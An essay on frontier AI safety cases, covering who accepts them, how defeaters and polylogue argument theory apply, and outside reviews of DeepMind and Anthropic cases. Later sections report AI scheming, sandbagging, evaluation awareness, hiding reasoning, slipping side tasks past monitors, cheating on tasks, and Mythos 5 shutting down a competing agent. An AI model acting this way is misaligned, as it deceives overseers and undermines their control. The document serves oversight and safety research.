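# Who accepts a frontier AI safety case: many parties, neutral deciders and legitimate decisions

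## Safety cases, their acceptance and the parties involved

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and other systems whose failure can kill people, usually before a major decision such as whether to license a plant. The British nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, companies had mostly shown that a system was safe by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that the rules gave a company little reason to examine the safety of its system as a whole, and other industries adopted safety cases as an alternative.

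Since 2024 researchers, governments and companies have tried to apply safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gave one of the definitions that later documents, such as the International AI Safety Report, rely on. Companies have been slower to put safety cases into practice. OpenAI called them an aspiration in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. By 18 November it reported, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it had introduced them. Other developers publish risk reports, which set out arguments about a model's risks and serve much the same purpose as a safety case, but do not always have its formal structure. It is uncertain whether any of this makes systems safer, because Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases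 work even in the older industries, though most practitioners there believe that they do.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement about the system. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) gives the example "the train is safe". Evidence consists of test results, records and other observable facts. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually by breaking a broad claim into narrower ones until each can be checked against some piece of evidence.

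Buhl and colleagues add two further components, an objective and a scope. The objective defines "safe enough". In their sketch of a case, the system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, for instance that users reach the model only through the developer's servers, and that the developer writes a new case once later improvements exceed a stated margin. To make a safety case, a developer must explain why its test results show that the system meets the objective, not just list the tests it ran.

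Buhl and colleagues expected early cases for AI to use an inability argument, which claims that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The developer names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and presents tests in which the model falls short. Once a model passes a threshold, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards hold or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm, and in 2024 no one had well-established methods for showing either. Feakins and colleagues object to the timing. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, with testing as one step among many, whereas in most work on frontier AI the argument rests on the absence of bad results at the moment of release. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, since Buhl and colleagues also want developers to start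 the case early and keep updating it after release.

A defeater is a reason that, if true, weakens or removes support for a claim in the safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by target. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think a claim is false, an undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater exposes a flaw in the step from premises to conclusion.

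Each type turns up in the one detailed outside review of a published frontier AI case by people with almost no inside access. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Severe harm, the company reasoned, would require both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and some awareness of the model's own situation, and its tests indicated that the model lacked at least one of these. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and reported their results in Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2026), *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Some of what they found:

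- The case assumed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to July 2024, when one faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and nobody had needed any stealth (a rebutting defeater).
- DeepMind had no proof that the model was not sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on the tests (undermining).
- The tests recorded behaviour on particular tasks, while the claim concerned the absence of a dangerous capability in general (undercutting).

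The reviewers concluded that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They applied the standard they would use for a release decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make one or had written it as research. They also credited the company with stating its argument, and some of its own defeaters, more openly than most.

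The team that writes a safety case is also responsible for finding its defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, ask the team to search for them systematically and record the search, to guard against confirmation bias. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the case is incomplete until the team has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that a team should write down why it dismissed a defeater, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning later.

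### Acceptance as a decision

A person or body accepts a safety case when they decide it is good enough to act on. Accepting a case does not make its claims true. A board can reasonably accept a claim that later turns out to be false, or reject a true one because the evidence for it is thin.

Accepting a safety case is a decision, so someone has to answer for it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that the person who signs may not understand the case, because release schedules are short and AI tools can now generate coherent-looking documents that no human has thought through. They propose that decision-makers write a short safety case about their own understanding, showing that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and listing what remains unclear to them. Decision-makers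 also need to know where the case simplifies. Every case treats some convenient falsehood as true, for example that a set of test tasks stands in for real attacks, and the decision-maker has to judge whether it is "true enough" for the decision at hand. The group has applied the method to an invented robotics company, but has not yet tried the tests meant to show whether a decision-maker really understands.

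### Proponent and challenger

Most accounts of safety case review describe two parties. The proponent, typically the engineer responsible for the system, asserts and defends the case. The challenger, typically an independent assessor, looks for weaknesses. *Computer-assisted safety argument review* turns this into a dialogue with set rules, which software built at the University of York enforces. The proponent lays out claims and evidence. The challenger may ask a question, demand a reason, offer a counter-argument, or ask the proponent to resolve a conflict between two claims. Before ending a turn, the proponent must respond to every one of these moves, and must either support or withdraw any claim that has been challenged. The aim is a position both parties can accept, and rounds continue until the challenger accepts or rejects the case or the proponent gives up.

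The burden of proof lies on whoever claims that a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues count a system as unsafe unless someone argues convincingly that it is safe. A challenger therefore only has to raise a defeater that the developer cannot answer, without showing that the model is dangerous, and a question that nobody can settle counts against release.

The York rules suit reviews in which one assessor represents everyone with an interest in the outcome, and the review ends when that assessor is satisfied. A frontier AI safety case has more readers, and they want different things from it. Argumentation theorists call an argument among several parties with several positions a polylogue.

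### The parties and their roles

The developer is the proponent. It trains the model, holds most of the evidence and decides whether to release the model, unless the law provides otherwise. An evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, is an outside body that tests models or reviews risk claims. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. An auditor checks a company against a standard or the company's own policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors with secure access to non-public information, so that companies stop "grading their own homework". Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, do their own research and have published sketches of safety arguments.

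Independent researchers mostly work from what a company chooses to publish. The six who reviewed the DeepMind case had almost no contact with the company beyond receiving a clarification of its main claim before they started and sending it a draft near the end. Employees know far more but have less freedom to speak. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have questioned whether their most advanced internal models can be released safely. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said publicly that the companies are not nearly careful enough, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. The public is also a party, and includes users, businesses that build on the model, and people who never use it but still bear some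 of the risk.

Any of the outside parties can fill one of three roles:

| Role | What the party does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Assesses the argument | The six researchers who examined the DeepMind case |
| Adviser | Recommends a decision | Outside experts whose opinions go to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Adjudicator | Makes a decision that binds the parties | A nuclear regulator that must approve a safety case before it grants a licence |

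The effect of a written objection depends on the role of whoever raises it. A developer can read a reviewer's objection and do nothing. It can also overrule an adviser, though it may have to explain why. For the Safety Advisory Group, outside experts' opinions are one input among several, according to the framework text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). An adjudicator's objection stops the release. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a new review body might start by giving advice and gain the power to decide once it has enough skill and staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation that would let regulators block the training and release of models whose risks they judge unacceptable, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

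### An invented example: Model M

Suppose a developer wants to release Model M to anyone with a free account. The developer's main worry is cyberattacks, so it tests models on 100 hacking tasks and treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least 50. Model M solves 31. The developer publishes a safety case claiming that Model M is safe enough to release widely because its score is below the threshold.

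An evaluator replies that the tests understate what Model M can do, because the developer ran it without the software tools a real attacker would give it. With those tools, the model might solve many more tasks.

A civil group accepts the number 31 but disputes that a risk of this size, imposed on outsiders, is "safe enough". Its members are patients of hospitals that criminals might attack with Model M's help. They will gain little from the release, nobody consulted them, and the developer alone chose the threshold of 50.

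The civil group's question has already come up in practice. Google DeepMind researchers wrote in 2025 that society, not the company, should decide which harms count as severe. The outside reviewers of the DeepMind case replied that the company still had to state what scale of harm its case covered. They found no definition, so they chose their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

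### Working out which arguments stand

A reader who has heard all these replies needs some way of telling which arguments survive. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, supplied one that later work on formal argumentation builds on. He ignores the content of arguments altogether. An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" records which argument attacks which. An argument A is acceptable with respect to a set S if S attacks every argument that attacks A; in other words, S defends A. Dung then defines a function F that takes a set S and returns all the arguments acceptable with respect to it:

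F(S) = {A : A is acceptable with respect to S}

The grounded extension is the smallest set that F returns unchanged. If there are finitely many arguments, one can find it by starting from the empty set ∅ and applying F repeatedly until it adds no new arguments.

Take three arguments from the dispute over Model M, the last of them a new reply from the developer:

- *a*: Model M is safe enough to release, because it solves 31 tasks and the threshold is 50.
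- *b*: The tests understate what Model M can do, because it had no tools.
- *c*: The developer ran the tests again with the evaluator's own tools, and Model M solved 38.

Here *b* attacks *a*, and *c* attacks *b*. The computation takes three steps.

1. F(∅) = {*c*}. The empty set defends nothing, so only an argument without attackers gets in.
2. F({*c*}) = {*a*, *c*}. The only attacker of *a* is *b*, and *c* attacks *b*. Argument *b* stays out because nothing attacks *c*.
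3. F({*a*, *c*}) = {*a*, *c*}. Nothing changes, so this is the grounded extension.

The safety claim stands, but it would have fallen if the exchange had ended with *b*. If the evaluator now shows that the second round of tests was faulty, *c* drops out, *b* returns and *a* falls again. Dung summed up the principle with an old saying about having the last word.

Suppose that *b* and *c* attack each other, because the evaluator thinks a real attacker would have better tools than those in the second round. Every argument is now attacked by another, so F(∅) is empty, and so is the grounded extension. Someone who reasons this cautiously accepts neither side, and since the burden of proof lies on the developer, the safety claim has not been established. Formal models of adjudication add a neutral party who can break such a tie.

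The civil group's objection, *g*, attacks *a*, and nobody has answered it. When *g* is added to the original chain, F(∅) is {*c*, *g*}, and applying F again gives the same set. The safety claim is therefore rejected, even though the developer won its exchange with the evaluator. Further testing would not change this, because the civil group does not dispute the scores. Dung's method starts from a finished list of arguments and attacks, so someone has to decide whether *g* belongs on it. A developer that leaves *g* off gets {*a*, *c*} and releases the model.

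## From two parties to many: the polylogue view

An analyst who assumes that every argument has one proponent and one opponent can overlook the civil group's objection to Model M, because the developer already fills the role of defending the release and the evaluator the role of attacking it. The argumentation theorists Marcin Lewiński and Mark Aakhus think this assumption distorts most public disputes. In *Argumentation in Complex Communication* (2023) they call it the dyadic reduction, a dyad being a pair. It treats an argument as two parties trading reasons on both sides of one issue, in one place, until one convinces the other.

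The book opens with two neighbours in a café, one of whom jokingly offers to buy some property from the other. Someone overhears, and two days later an estate agent gets in touch. The owner shares the property with three siblings, and they cannot agree on a price. Before the sale can go through, the bank requires an inspection and the government requires proof of the boundaries. Describing all this as a buyer and a seller settling on a price leaves out several people who could have stopped the sale.

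An argument is a polylogue when it has more than two positions, however many people are talking. Lewiński (2013), in *Polylogical fallacies*, counts everyone who consistently argues for the same position as one party, so a parliamentary debate between two disciplined political parties is still a two-party argument. The number of possible positions also depends on the question. "Is the defendant guilty?" has two answers, while "Who should govern?" can have as many as there are candidates. Lewiński's polylogues begin with open questions like the second.

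### Players, positions and places

On 30 December 2013 a train carrying crude oil hit a derailed grain train outside Casselton, North Dakota, and exploded. In *Advancing Polylogical Analysis of Large-Scale Argumentation*, Aakhus and Lewiński (2016) used a New York Times report on the accident to identify the players, positions and places of the dispute, meaning who was arguing, what they were arguing for, and where. The report contained many more parties than the oil "producers" and "critics" that the newspaper had set against each other.

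Two federal bodies, for instance, criticised the industry, but they had different jobs. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, so it asked what had caused the crash and who was at fault. The regulators write binding rules in consultation with the industry, so they argued about what companies should do in future.

The positions do not line up behind two camps either:

- An industry group for the owners of freight cars said that existing tank cars already gave substantial protection, and proposed minor changes over ten years.
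- The railroad companies' association wanted owners to refit the old cars or phase them out quickly.
- The state governor's first priority was better tank cars.
- The owner of the local coffee shop said most people thought that both oil production and the trains should slow down.

The railroads and the residents both oppose the car owners, but for different reasons. Aakhus and Lewiński read the railroads' reasons as commercial, since more accidents would hold back the oil business, while the residents wanted less of that business. Sorting the parties into "for" and "against" puts the two on the same side and hides this difference.

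Aakhus and Lewiński found five places in the report: the coffee shop, a closed meeting between railroad executives and federal officials, a private negotiation between regulators and the industry, the home of the assistant fire chief (whose wife suggested they sell up and move), and the newspaper itself. A place, in their sense, includes both the location and the rules and expectations that settle who may speak and what counts as relevant. At the coffee shop anyone could say the trains frightened them, but nobody there could see the oil industry's test data. After meeting regulators, the American Petroleum Institute promised to share that data, which it had called proprietary.

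Parties also compete over where an argument takes place. Political scientists call it venue shopping when a party looks for the forum most likely to favour its side. In 1995 campaigners accused Shell of complicity in the death of the Nigerian activist Ken Saro-Wiwa, and the company replied with a paid article in major newspapers. Frans van Eemeren, a founder of an influential two-party theory of argument, observed that Shell answered the charge of supporting the military regime as if it were a question of policy and not of blame. Aakhus and Lewiński point out that this shift allows more positions. On a question of blame the company is guilty or innocent, but on a question of policy it might leave Nigeria, stay and change its ways, or carry on as before.

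The oil train study demonstrates a method without testing it. It relies on a single newspaper article, and Aakhus and Lewiński did not follow the arguments through the five places in any detail. But it shows that sorting people into producers and critics hides disagreements that a regulator would need to know about.

### Two ways of reducing a polylogue

Lewiński and Aakhus (2014) write in *Argumentative Polylogues in a Dialectical Framework* that analysts usually reduce a polylogue by either sorting the parties into two camps or splitting the dispute into many two-party exchanges. Their example is a five-member academic committee with three positions on who should be researcher of the year.

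Suppose committee members A and D both oppose C's candidate, but each wants a different person to win. An analyst who sorts the committee into two camps puts A and D together. If C's candidate drops out, A and D will argue with each other, and the two-camp analysis won't cover that argument.

The analyst can instead study three separate exchanges: A against C, D against C, and A against D. This keeps the rivalry between A and D but loses the connections between the exchanges. For example, A might hold back a good criticism of C's candidate because it would also count against her own, and an analyst who studies only the exchange between A and C cannot explain her silence.

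Lewiński gives a simpler example, in which three people choose a flight from Lisbon to Windsor in Canada. A suggests a 16-hour flight for €800. B finds a 14-hour flight at the same price and wins the exchange. C then finds a 12-hour flight, also for €800, which beats B's flight by the standard B used against A.

### Two candidate fallacies

If polylogues have their own norms, it should be possible to break them. Lewiński proposes two fallacies that, he argues, make full sense only with more than two parties.

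One is the false dilemma, which he illustrates with Egypt's 2012 presidential election. Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood presented himself as the candidate of the revolution against a corrupt regime. Ahmed Shafiq, who had served in that regime, said he stood for stability and a civil state, and the Brotherhood for chaos and a sectarian one. Both spoke as if a point against one of them were a point for the other. Hamdeen Sabahy opposed both the old regime and the Islamists. His candidacy showed that Morsi's and Shafiq's positions were contrary, meaning that both could be wrong. The two men had treated them as contradictory, meaning that exactly one had to be right.

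Logicians and argumentation theorists already know this fallacy, but Lewiński thinks they look for the fault in the wrong place. The inference "A or B; not A; therefore B" is valid, so the fault must lie in a premise that leaves out C, and logic has no rule about which options a premise should include. Since Aristotle, dialectic, the study of argument as a regulated discussion, has started from yes-or-no questions, which leave no room for a third answer. Lewiński locates the fault at the start of the discussion, when someone keeps a position from entering it.

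He calls the other fallacy the collateral straw man. The speaker attributes one opponent's view to another, rather than distorting a view to make it easier to attack, as in an ordinary straw man. Lewiński invents an exchange in which Shafiq warns that continuing the revolution will turn Egypt into a second Iran. Sabahy replies that this depends on how Egyptians lead it, and Shafiq retorts that Sabahy has just said the people want an Islamic order. Shafiq reports the words fairly, but it was Morsi who had said them, not Sabahy.

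There is a stronger case for explaining these fallacies in a new way than for calling them new. Lewiński concedes that two-party theory easily detects the collateral straw man, because Sabahy never held the view under attack. But the theory doesn't explain why the mistake is tempting. Morsi and Sabahy both wanted the old regime gone, so they looked like one opponent. The false dilemma supports Lewiński better, because detecting it requires knowing that a third position exists.

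### How far the two-party model goes

Pragma-dialectics, the theory that van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed in Amsterdam, offers the best-developed defence of working with two parties. A dispute begins when someone puts forward a claim and someone else doubts it. That is the simplest type, and the theory builds more complicated disputes out of it:

| Type of dispute | What the parties do | Example from Model M |
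|---|---|---|
| Single non-mixed | One party defends a claim and the other only doubts it | The developer says that its tests are sound, and the evaluator asks for proof |
| Single mixed | One party defends a claim and the other defends its opposite | The evaluator says that the tests are unsound |
| Multiple non-mixed | One party defends several claims and the other only doubts them | The evaluator doubts both the tests and the threshold |
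| Multiple mixed | The dispute covers several claims, and the other party defends the opposite of at least one | The evaluator doubts the tests and says that the threshold is too high |

The theory also covers a party who answers a claim with a rival one. If I say that candidate X should win and you say that Y should, you are committed to denying my claim, and both claims are in dispute.

Defenders of pragma-dialectics can treat a dispute among many parties as a set of two-party disputes. The philosopher Daniel Bonevac objected that someone who faces several opponents at once has to meet demands that no single exchange contains. He gave the example of President Clinton, who often had to answer Republicans and his fellow Democrats at the same time. Agnès van Rees replied that pragma-dialectics already recognises arguers with several opponents, and that one can usefully view their discussions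 as several two-party ones. Eveline Feteris analysed court proceedings this way, as one discussion between the prosecution and the judge and another between the defence and the judge.

Analysing a dispute as a set of two-party exchanges is practical because a reviewer can settle whether a particular reply answers a particular objection. A reviewer who cannot do that has little hope of judging the whole dispute. Aakhus and Lewiński accept that two-party analysis is adequate, and even necessary, for individual clashes. Real arguments are messier than the model, but that is no objection to it, because pragma-dialectics describes how a reasonable discussion should go.

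In *Monologue, dilogue or polylogue* (2011), Lewiński tested the method on an invented debate about a national budget with three incompatible positions. A centre-left government proposes a mix of spending cuts and tax rises. The left wants fewer cuts and more taxes, especially on the rich, and the right wants more cuts and smaller tax rises. When the government says that experts support its balance, each opposition party cites its own experts, who say opposite things.

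The government needs only an abstention from the right, so it replies to the right alone. It points to a 5% pay cut for all public workers and says the tax rise is small. The right abstains and the budget passes. An analyst who looks only at the government and the right sees a relevant and successful reply. One who looks only at the government and the left sees either silence or an admission that the cuts are large, which was the left's complaint. The government could also tell the left that the cuts are small. Pragma-dialectics does not require an arguer to be consistent across separate discussions, but here everyone sits in the same parliament and can hear both answers.

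Debating in pairs may also fail to produce an overall result. Lewiński imagines that the left defeats the government, the government defeats the right, and the right defeats the left, so nobody can say which position is strongest. Panels that vote on options two at a time can produce the same kind of cycle.

An analyst can therefore use pragma-dialectics to describe three incompatible positions and judge every clash between them, but needs further rules to reach a verdict on the discussion as a whole. Lewiński suggests these rules might cover who has to answer whom, which parties need to share starting points, whether replies to different opponents must be consistent, and whether the winner has to beat one opponent or all of them. He expects the basic rules to stay the same. In the oil train paper, he and Aakhus left open whether to extend the two-party theories or build a new one.

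Extending the two-party model to many parties looks sufficient for safety cases. The developer bears the burden of proof, so its claim has to survive every challenger, and if the arguments defeat one another in a circle with no winner, that counts against release. A reviewer can check the developer's replies to one challenger at a time, require them to be consistent with one another, and then ask whether any objection remains.

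### Model M as a polylogue

The open question about Model M is on what terms, if any, the developer should release it. The dispute then looks like this:

| Player | Position | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Release the model to anyone with a free account | Its published safety case; a private exchange with the evaluator |
| Evaluator | Release it only if it stays below the threshold when it has an attacker's tools | The private exchange; its own public report |
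| Civil group | Do not release it widely until people at risk have had a say in the threshold | Newspapers; a public meeting at a hospital |

A good second round of tests would satisfy the evaluator but not the civil group. The developer might still see them as one group of critics, because both oppose the release as it stands.

The second score of 38 does not satisfy the civil group. It gives the group a new argument, that the risk to hospitals is larger than the developer first stated because the model solved seven more tasks once it had tools. Lewiński (2021) argues that one utterance can do several things at once for different listeners. By announcing the new score, the developer corrects its earlier tests for the evaluator and reassures its customers, while the civil group hears an admission of greater risk.

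Both fallacies could easily occur here. A spokesperson might tell the public meeting that the developer must either release Model M to everyone or leave hospitals without a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems. That is a false dilemma, because the developer could release the model only to hospital security teams. The spokesperson might also tell the civil group, "You said our tests were too weak, so we improved them." That is a collateral straw man, because the evaluator, not the civil group, made that criticism.

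An objection can be settled between some parties and still open for others. Suppose the evaluator writes privately to the developer that the second round of tests has satisfied it, but their contract keeps the new results confidential. This settles the complaint about missing tools between the two of them. People at the hospital have read only the safety case and the evaluator's first report, so they still have good reason to raise the complaint.

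As before, *a* is the developer's safety claim, *b* is the complaint about tools, *c* is the second round of tests, and *g* is the civil group's objection to the threshold. The private exchange contains *a*, *b* and *c*, so its grounded extension under Dung's method is {*a*, *c*} and the safety claim stands. The public meeting contains *a*, *b* and *g*, so its grounded extension is {*b*, *g*} and the claim falls. Each group has reasoned correctly from the arguments it has. If the developer published the second round of tests, that would answer the complaint about tools at the meeting too, and only *g* would still stand against the safety claim.

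## The view that developers should decide after outside review

Under current practice, the developer decides whether Model M goes on general release. One view of safety cases leaves that decision with the developer, provided that people outside the company have examined its argument first and that it has dealt with what they found.

The first argument for this view is that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. Much of the evidence about a model never leaves the company that trained it, including what the training rewarded, what staff noticed in early versions and how well the monitoring works. Outsiders can ask for this evidence but often cannot check it. When METR reviewed a report by Anthropic in 2025, it asked how Anthropic had estimated the increase in computing power behind its newer model. Anthropic explained its method, but METR still could not directly verify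 the estimates. A regulator with the power to decide would have the same difficulty.

Another reason for the developer to decide is that it trains the model, profits from it and has to answer for the harm the model does. If an outside body approved the release, the developer could use the approval to deflect blame for that harm, and its staff might focus on satisfying the approver instead of looking for what could go wrong.

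A developer can also act quickly. In a letter that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei says that Anthropic had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but held back general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then it offered them only to a limited group of partners for defensive work. He thinks Anthropic probably gave up a good part of a several-month lead by waiting. Amodei was answering a critic and had reason to choose a flattering example, but the delay is the kind of decision that defenders of this view have in mind.

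Developers lack distance from their own work, because their staff have spent months on a model and usually want to see it released. Outside reviewers can notice an assumption that the team stopped questioning long ago. Review can work even if the reviewers can't block a release. If they publish their criticisms, customers, journalists and lawmakers can see which ones the company has ignored, and the company has to expect the same criticisms next time.

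### Who accepts the risk at three companies

Frontier developers publish frameworks that state which dangers they test for, what they do when a model comes close to a threshold, and who decides. The three below differ in their details.

| Company and framework | Who decides | When outsiders come in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | The chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have veto points on big advances in capability | The company will "work towards a practice of" comprehensive, public outside review of its Risk Reports |
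| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | The chief executive or a delegate accepts any remaining risk, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The board can reverse the decision | The company works with outside testers when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and they are available. The Group can also ask outside experts for an opinion |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before release | The company involves outside experts as it sees the need |

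The entry for Anthropic follows Mowshowitz's account in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose part of its board, so the trust is the closest thing to an outsider with a say in the decision at any of the three companies. Otherwise, the people who decide work for the company or sit on its board, and no outside reviewer has to agree before a release.

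Companies also revise these documents often. Anthropic had changed its rules on the governance and review of risk reports by August 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz reads version 3.0 as a plan because the company can change it at any time, and he concludes that Anthropic is mostly asking outsiders to trust it. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

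Developers have a reason to revise their own policies, because a rule written for one generation of models can make little sense for the next. But then the same people both accept the risk and write the rules for accepting it. If an outside reviewer finds that a model breaches the policy, the company can weaken that objection by rewriting the policy.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

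Anthropic's sabotage reports offer the best evidence on how this arrangement works, because METR has reviewed them repeatedly, with access to private material. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own, against their developers' intentions, and contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and a review by METR, as practice for obligations it might later have under its own policy.

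The pilot report covered nine ways sabotage might lead to disaster, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of later models. Three general claims supported the low estimate. Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks while doing such tasks. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

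METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared with METR's team: the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that the model had not reached one of its autonomy thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately doing badly on tests at any point in its training. Another was that Anthropic had not directly penalised the model for reasoning about deception or other misconduct.

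To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. METR had completed one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, and METR could not publish the answers for others to examine.

The checklist did lead to an important correction. A model's written reasoning is good evidence about its motives only if training has not taught it what to leave out. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic had the records all along but corrected its answer only after METR pressed it, and METR could not have found the right answer without Anthropic's help.

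METR rated each claim on three scales: whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It called an issue minor if it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, significant if it created real uncertainty about a particular claim but did not change the conclusion, and critical if it was likely to affect the conclusion. METR found no critical issues and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

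METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about hidden motives. Anthropic had argued that a deceptive Opus 4 would have to hide its motives whenever anyone watched it, and work out how to do so without any written reasoning, which seemed very unlikely for a model that struggled with complex tasks. METR answered that concealment might take no planning, because training could teach a model never to mention such motives, especially if it had penalised the model for doing so.

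The same objection applied to Anthropic's tests, because a model might learn to recognise a test without reasoning about it and behave well only when tested. METR thought this problem, called evaluation awareness, cast meaningful doubt on alignment tests that Anthropic relied on heavily. METR still considered hidden misalignment unlikely, because of its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4.

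#### The review of March 2026

METR did a similar review for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). This time Anthropic made four general claims, including that its alignment tests had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from those tests. METR asked the company more than two dozen questions and agreed with its conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR recorded its own position on the claim about hiding goals as "uncertain".

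It again doubted the tests, because it expected the model to recognise that many of the scenarios were artificial. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. If the alignment tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, they might also have missed more serious misbehaviour.

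Another objection concerned Anthropic's evidence for the limits of what the model could do, which was mainly a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, but five had changed their minds after the company followed up with them. Three of the five had first called it likely, and two had thought it already possible. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them, and recommended tests that could set a firmer upper limit.

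Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at slipping suspicious side tasks past a monitor when told to do so. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

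#### The review of October 2026

Anthropic's report of August 2026 covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that the company was using internally. Its argument about misalignment had grown to eight main claims. ITmedia's *Anthropic Raises Its Frontier AI Risk Assessment One Level* (2026, in Japanese) explains that Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" because of how the models had behaved in tests. In one experiment, Mythos 5 shut down a competing AI agent in the same workspace.

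Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. So METR had less to go on than in March, although Anthropic now rated the risk higher. The two organisations had agreed the terms before Anthropic gave six METR employees much wider access that month, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

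### The outside review of the DeepMind case

The six researchers who reviewed Google DeepMind's scheming case had far less access than METR did, so their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, indicates what a review can achieve using only published documents.

The team used Assurance 2.0, the method that requires a systematic search for defeaters, and set out the case as linked claims, arguments and evidence. Each member first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. To check the case's scope and logic, two members then each took one main branch of the argument and criticised each other's work. The team also built its own model of the system, worked out ways it could cause harm, and wrote counter-cases.

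Much of what the reviewers found concerned missing definitions. They had to define "severe harm" themselves, and they could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" was just as unclear. It could mean use by DeepMind's researchers, which would expose relatively few systems, or use across Google, a company of about 185,000 people, where the model might work on Search, Android or Gmail. The reviewers would demand much stronger evidence for use across Google.

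DeepMind also didn't state what behaviour would show that the case no longer held, and the reviewers wanted it to do so. Its argument depended on the model being weak at stealth or unaware of its situation, but the company was trying to improve some of the abilities behind stealth and situational awareness because they make a product more useful.

They then looked for counterexamples to the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and found another besides the CrowdStrike outage. In August 2012, without anyone needing to hide anything, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

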